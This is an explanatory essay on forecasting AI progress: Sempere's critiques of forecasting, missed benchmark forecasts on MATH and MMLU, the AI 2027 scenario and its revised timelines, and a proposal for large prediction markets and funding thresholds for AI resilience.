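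Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late to be useful. Money is also a poor incentive for questions about extreme wealth, because a prize for predicting it would be worth little once everyone was rich. And if forecasters announce a high risk, people may act to reduce it. A question could ask how high the risk would be if nobody acted, but nobody can resolve it once people have acted. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that Metaculus had introduced pairs of conditional questions that April. Each pair asks for the chance of one event with and without another, but only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked.

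Definitions are another obstacle. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even the price of computing power can be unclear, for example when a start-up raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays them $1 billion for chips and data centres. A set of overlapping questions can help, but it costs more and can be dull to forecast on.

Sempere also thought that AI questions were too far removed from decisions. His examples from Metaculus included the number of papers on language processing and the software industry's share of US GDP. He suggested asking instead whether a particular AI safety research agenda would succeed, or whether a funder would support an organisation again, though he admitted that these might be worse as forecasting questions. He wanted more systematic data on AI progress. He also complained that low pay kept forecasting a hobby, so forecasters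 had little time for research and many left.

Sempere's most basic worry was about Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with several hypotheses and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. This goes wrong if none of the hypotheses is true, which is known as the grain of truth problem. He suspected that the problem applied to AI, since most observers had failed to predict the rise of large language models. But he didn't want to replace probabilities with scenarios, which might rely even more on knowing in advance what form events would take. He thought that forecasting "does OK" compared with the alternatives, including books, think-tank reports and trusting famous thinkers.

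### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind's forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition maths problems from his own research group. The best score at the time was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022. The result was 50.3 percent, far out in the tail of their forecast, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. They had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025. Google published the result on the day the question closed, so their forecast would have looked much more accurate a day earlier.

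Part of the error came from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide some forecasts could be. Eli Lifland, another member of Samotsvety, had complained about this for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, where progress was also much faster than predicted. Lifland estimated a 40 percent chance that his 90 percent interval would have included the MMLU result if the interface had allowed a wider range. But he hadn't used the maximum width on MATH, and he was 90 percent sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

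Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety around $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, using a tool without those limits. The June 2022 result had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast. That summer, Sempere told his readers the jump had surprised him too.

The habit of expecting slow change and the lack of data explain this miss better than the other possible causes. One commenter pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. A collection of such cases might have persuaded forecasters to allow for a big jump. The grain of truth problem fits less well, since the forecasters had considered scores above 50 percent and were mainly wrong about when models would reach them. Low pay isn't a good explanation, since Samotsvety received a high hourly rate. Vague definitions and distant deadlines can't explain the miss,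 because MATH has clear answers and the forecasters had to look less than a year ahead.

The next year's results gave some support to Sempere's doubts about generalist forecasters. MATH scores reached 69.6 percent by June 2023, and Steinhardt judged that Metaculus and his own forecasts had done well (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In the existential risk tournament that Sempere had covered, AI experts looked better than superforecasters, whose first forecasts gave only a 5 percent chance that MATH scores would exceed 55 percent in 2024.

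Sempere suggested giving more weight to the long-term forecasts of people who do well on short-term questions. He called this a "Faustian bargain", because short-term accuracy doesn't guarantee long-term accuracy. Steinhardt's results suggest that the rankings can also be unstable. Steinhardt put Metaculus ahead of Hypermind overall in 2023, but that was based on two benchmarks, and he thought Hypermind had done better on MATH. Sempere's other suggestions were to track explicit hypotheses about AI as evidence came in, and to pay for the development of better forecasting methods.

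Forecasters have since done better on some benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They still underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, predicting 62 percent when the best score was 82 percent.

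## AI 2027 and the proposal for large prediction markets on AI

Sempere gave the AI 2027 scenario four short paragraphs in *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025*, the April 2025 issue. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published earlier that month, predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It tells a detailed story of how that might happen, in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

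Sempere found AI 2027 "pretty neat" but thought it underrated the grain of truth problem, which he had written about in 2023. He expected unknown unknowns to make 2030 different from anything in the scenario.

He also wondered why some projects on AI get polished websites and newspaper coverage while others stay on Tumblr. He wrote that better ideas win more followers, but that some ideas also make their followers more eager to spread them and raise money. He thought one cluster of views about AI "will get you showered with money", while criticising those views took effort and brought little reward. He gave no figures to support this. Open Philanthropy was funding his newsletter at the time.

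Sempere's third objection was that the two top forecasters who had contributed, Eli Lifland and Tolga Bilge, gave much higher odds to AI catastrophe and rapid AI progress than the median top forecaster. He believed most top forecasters did not expect AI to have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution any time soon. But he added that it is hard to sample forecasters fairly, since those more worried about AI will be keener to join a project on AI risk.

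Estimates from different groups show how much the choice of forecasters matters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the existential risk tournament that Sempere covered in 2022 gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI existed. A year later Samotsvety, the group to which both Sempere and Lifland belonged, put AGI by 2030 at about 28 percent. The definitions differed, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that Samotsvety's members were selected for their interest in AI. It adds that all these forecasters had proved their skill on near-term events, and that this skill may not carry over to something so new.

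Sempere advised the AI 2027 team, which was offering bets, to make them large, use a proper legal template, and bet more on doom itself than on individual benchmarks. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about whether AI will kill everyone, so a bet on benchmarks may not address the main dispute.

### The authors' case

Kokotajlo and colleagues based AI 2027 on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They wrote the scenario one period at a time up to the ending, then threw it away and did it again. They accepted that it was only one of many possible futures, but thought claims about the future are usually too vague to be useful. They also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The prizes partly answer the grain of truth objection by bringing in more hypotheses, but they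 can't bring in scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Other critics thought the scenario left out bottlenecks. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, recommended a podcast to these critics in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He joked that listeners could make a drinking game out of how often Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied that the model already included the bottlenecks and would be even faster without them.

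The date caused the most confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates. Lifland, who posts on the EA Forum as elifland, also explained that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, and that the draft was nearly finished when Kokotajlo moved it to 2028. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, but Lifland later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own.

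Lifland also answered the pseudonymous writer titotal's long critique of the model behind the dates. The model extrapolates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of that length comes faster than the one before. Lifland had given this a 45 percent chance, and titotal objected that there was little evidence for it. Lifland replied that even if it were ruled out, there would still be a more than 10 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, compared with roughly 25 to 40 percent in the updated model. He agreed that more empirical testing would be good but said it wasn't feasible yet, and he called the model the "least bad" one available. He conceded several mistakes, including a publicised graph that didn't show the model's typical path, and awarded titotal $500. The award is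 to his credit, but it is small for such a detailed critique, which lends some support to Sempere's complaint that criticism pays poorly.

As for the median top forecaster, Lifland doubted that anyone had shown that superforecasters reliably beat experts in a field. Later evidence supports his doubt, at least on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Those who had overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

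### How the dates moved

For most of a year the scenario looked too fast. In a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that his group's timelines had become a bit longer. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July.

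The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, was by then publishing regular updates to its forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier.

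A much bigger change came after METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance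 that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why they hadn't expected it but reached no strong conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast didn't depend on repairing the model, but nearly all of their reasoning assumed that recent acceleration would continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's report had shortened many people's timelines, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

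Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sempere's group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This is a group estimate, not Sempere's personal forecast or something he wrote in the newsletter. Sentinel usually pools the views of several forecasters. The group is not a neutral sample, since Sentinel lists Bilge, one of the two people Sempere had called extremely bullish, alongside Sempere as a writer of its weekly brief.

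Other forecasters moved less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform professionals in non-physical jobs by 2047, and the median expert by 2050, assuming it happened this century. The survey came before METR's report. Sempere was therefore right that AI 2027's contributors were unusual, but that is now a weaker reason to doubt them. His grain of truth objection was about what the world would look like in 2030, which nobody can check yet.

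### One hundred markets with $1 million each

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026), Sempere proposed using forecasting to prepare for AI. He asked readers to imagine 100 Polymarket questions about the future of AI, each with $1 million of liquidity. In 2021 he had called for subsidised markets, but with at most a few thousand dollars each.

The extra money would make it worth a skilled person's time to research a question. Suppose a funder puts $1 million into an automated pool like Manifold's, with the price starting at 50 percent. (Polymarket matches traders' offers with each other, so the numbers would differ.) Moving the price to 60 percent would cost a trader about $225,000, and if 60 percent was the correct probability, the trader's expected profit would be about $20,000. With $1,000 in the pool, it would be $20. The traders' profits come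 from the funder, who would get back about $333,000 of the $1 million if the price rose to 90 percent and the answer then turned out to be yes.

Some of the markets would estimate the size of a risk, and others would cover conditional questions. Sempere liked the conditional markets because people who disagree about the overall danger can still use them to decide which source of risk deserves attention first. He also thought public prices create common knowledge, since everyone can see the same number and knows that others see it too. Pundits who dismiss AI progress and enthusiasts who exaggerate it would find it harder to ignore a price backed by real money.

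The next step is to tie funding to the forecasts. Sempere compared this to flood warnings, which let aid groups prepare before the water arrives. A funder might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage. The funder could also commit to releasing the money when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5, 50 or 75 percent, possibly long before any attack. Funders could make such promises even about threats they don't believe in, because they would never have to pay if they were right. He also suggested that insurers might sell catastrophe cover at perhaps 5 cents per dollar, so that organisations such as Sentinel would have more money in an emergency.

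The thresholds would need careful design. In April 2026 Sentinel gave a 14 percent chance, with a range of 5 to 25 percent, that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, whether or not it involved AI. A fund set to open at 10 percent would have opened on the combined estimate but not on the lowest one. Traders could also manipulate the price. In the example pool, pushing it from 40 to 50 percent costs about $184,000, but the expected loss is only about $20,000 if 40 percent was correct. Someone who hoped to receive part of a $100 million fund might accept that loss. Other traders would raise the cost by trading against the manipulator, but it would be safer to require the price to stay above the threshold for several weeks. If traders expect the money to reduce the danger, they may also keep the price below the threshold.

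Sempere's last step was rapid response, because he did not trust any list of threats. If defenders spend heavily on stopping AI-enabled bioweapons, an attacker may choose something else. He noted that he had not foreseen that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader, would march on Moscow in 2023, or that he would then turn back. He thought the specifics of moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would have been just as hard to predict. He therefore wanted some money available for new kinds of emergencies. This is probably the most robust part of the plan, since the 100 market questions cover only things somebody has already thought of.

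He also warned that people could use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions, choosing sympathetic forecasters and collecting probabilities from people with nothing at stake. Real-money markets give forecasters a stake, but whoever pays for 100 questions still chooses the wording. He thought that good geopolitical forecasts might reach only a few years ahead, and that the limit for AI might be much shorter.

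He also did not think that $100 million on Polymarket was the best use of the money, and admitted there was "probably something hypnotic" to him about the numbers. He thought the plan was easy to scale and worth doing if funding was abundant, but that a few well-chosen forecasting organisations could do a good job for less. He said Sentinel wasn't the most efficient way to spend $100 million either.

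### Betting on extinction, and waiting ten years

One reader asked why anyone would bet real money on a position "they literally cannot win", since nobody could collect if AI killed everyone. The reader had seen people on a play-money site bet against extinction for free points, because they would be dead if they were wrong.

The objection also applies to disasters that some people survive. Suppose a market asks whether the world's population will fall by 10 percent within five years, and traders correctly believe there is a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance of a smaller catastrophe that would count. The chance of yes is 22 percent. But traders only care about the 80 percent of cases in which they are alive to be paid, and yes wins in 2 of those 80. The price would be about 2.5 percent, and anyone who took it as the risk would greatly underestimate the danger.

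People can get around this with private bets in which the pessimist is paid first. In Vasco Grilo's bet, for example, the pessimist receives $10,000 upfront and repays $20,000 later if AI doesn't kill everyone. Ignoring returns on savings, the pessimist breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50 percent. This fits Sempere's advice to bet on doom and use a legal template. It doesn't work well on an exchange, which holds traders' stakes until the end so that it never has to trust them to repay. The problem therefore rules out markets on extinction and distorts those on near-extinction, but it affects a question about a billion-dollar cyberattack much less.

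Markets that take years to resolve have a separate problem, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. In April 2025 Sempere noted that interest rates were becoming a problem for prediction markets, and linked to Eric Neyman's analysis of a market on the return of Jesus Christ. If a trader is certain that some AI disaster won't happen within ten years and buys a "No" share for $0.95, the share will pay $1, a return of 5.3 percent over the whole decade, while savings at 4 percent a year would grow by 48 percent.

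| What the trader does with $0.95 | Value after ten years |
|---|---|
| Buys "No", with no interest paid | $1.00 |
| Saves it at 4 percent a year | $1.41 |
| Buys "No" on a site paying 4 percent on the stake | $1.46 |

Without interest, this trader should pay no more than about 68 cents. "Yes" could therefore stay at 5 percent, or even 30 percent, and no one would have a good reason to correct it. If the site pays 4 percent on deposits, the trader no longer gives up interest by waiting, and buying "No" beats saving by the full 5 cents. Sempere mentioned that Polymarket paid a 4 percent rate on its market on whether J. D. Vance would win the 2028 election. Traders on a ten-year AI question would still have to trust that the site would survive and keep paying that rate. The funder would also lose interest, forgoing about $48 million if $100 million sat without interest for ten years.

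Paying interest would make an extinction market even less informative. If "No" earned as much as a savings account, both pessimists and optimists should buy it whenever it cost less than a dollar, and the price of "Yes" would fall towards zero regardless of what they believed.

### Disputed resolutions

The proposal would also put $100 million on Polymarket, which Sempere had criticised in *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* for resolving a market incorrectly and following up with what he called a very sloppy apology. The single error didn't bother him much, because he expected any system to fail sometimes and thought that perhaps only $700,000 to $5 million was at stake at the end, despite the market's $7 million in trading volume. He was more concerned that Polymarket might not refund the users. A company that profits from quickly written markets on hot topics, and pays nothing when one goes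 wrong, has little reason to write them carefully.

He was harsher about Kalshi, which he accused of pushing gambling under another name and of badly resolving a market on how many people watched the Oscars. A reader added that Kalshi had settled three football clubs' markets as "No" when the clubs were only halfway through two-game ties, and had given the same iPhone app two different rankings at the same time.

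Most questions about AI are far harder to judge than football results or app rankings. A question about an "AI-enabled cyberattack", for example, would need rules on how much the AI must have contributed and who counts the damage. A funder spending $1 million per question could pay experts to write those rules, but would also need an agreement with the site about refunds and who settles disputes.

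### The Cassandra problem and the year 2040

Even accurate and properly resolved markets don't help if nobody acts on them. Sempere called this the "Cassandra problem", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (December 2025). He had come to value distribution and help with decisions as well as the forecasts themselves, so he posted more on Twitter and hoped to use the newsletter to find users for promising new tools.

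In the AI resilience essay, he asked decision-makers to say beforehand which choices a forecast would affect. He thought forecasters would work harder on such questions. The money thresholds are the strongest form of this commitment, because a funder who has already promised to pay can't ignore the forecast.

In the April 2026 issue, which announced the end of the newsletter's grant, Sempere sounded less hopeful about markets. He wrote that prediction markets have trouble connecting to real decisions, so their operators may be tempted to turn them into casinos. He noted that little of the economist Robin Hanson's idea of markets on whether to fire a chief executive remained on Kalshi's front page. He contrasted this with buying shares in a company, where investors act on a forecast that a founder will succeed by funding them. That works well for start-ups, but nobody can buy shares in the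 absence of a catastrophe, so his funding thresholds and insurance still seem useful.

In the same issue, he argued that people spend too much time on whether AGI will arrive by 2028 or 2030. He found it easier to think about 2040, assuming only that current technology spreads and describing a world that reality will be "at least as wacky as". He expected language models to have automated a large part of today's intellectual work by then. He also expected strong pressure to use household robots in Europe, which has money and an ageing population, but was less sure how far self-driving taxis would spread beyond the US. He was unsure whether Americans would get a universal basic income, since voters would have the power to demand one but the owners of the new technology would have growing power too. He also wondered what would happen to countries without their own AI.

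This is consistent with his warning that foresight about AI is short, because he was setting a minimum, which doesn't require anyone to guess the right scenario. A minimum is a sensible way around the grain of truth problem that bothered him about AI 2027, and it gives a parent or a pension fund enough to start planning. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI development in 2027, because that decision depends heavily on the disputed dates.
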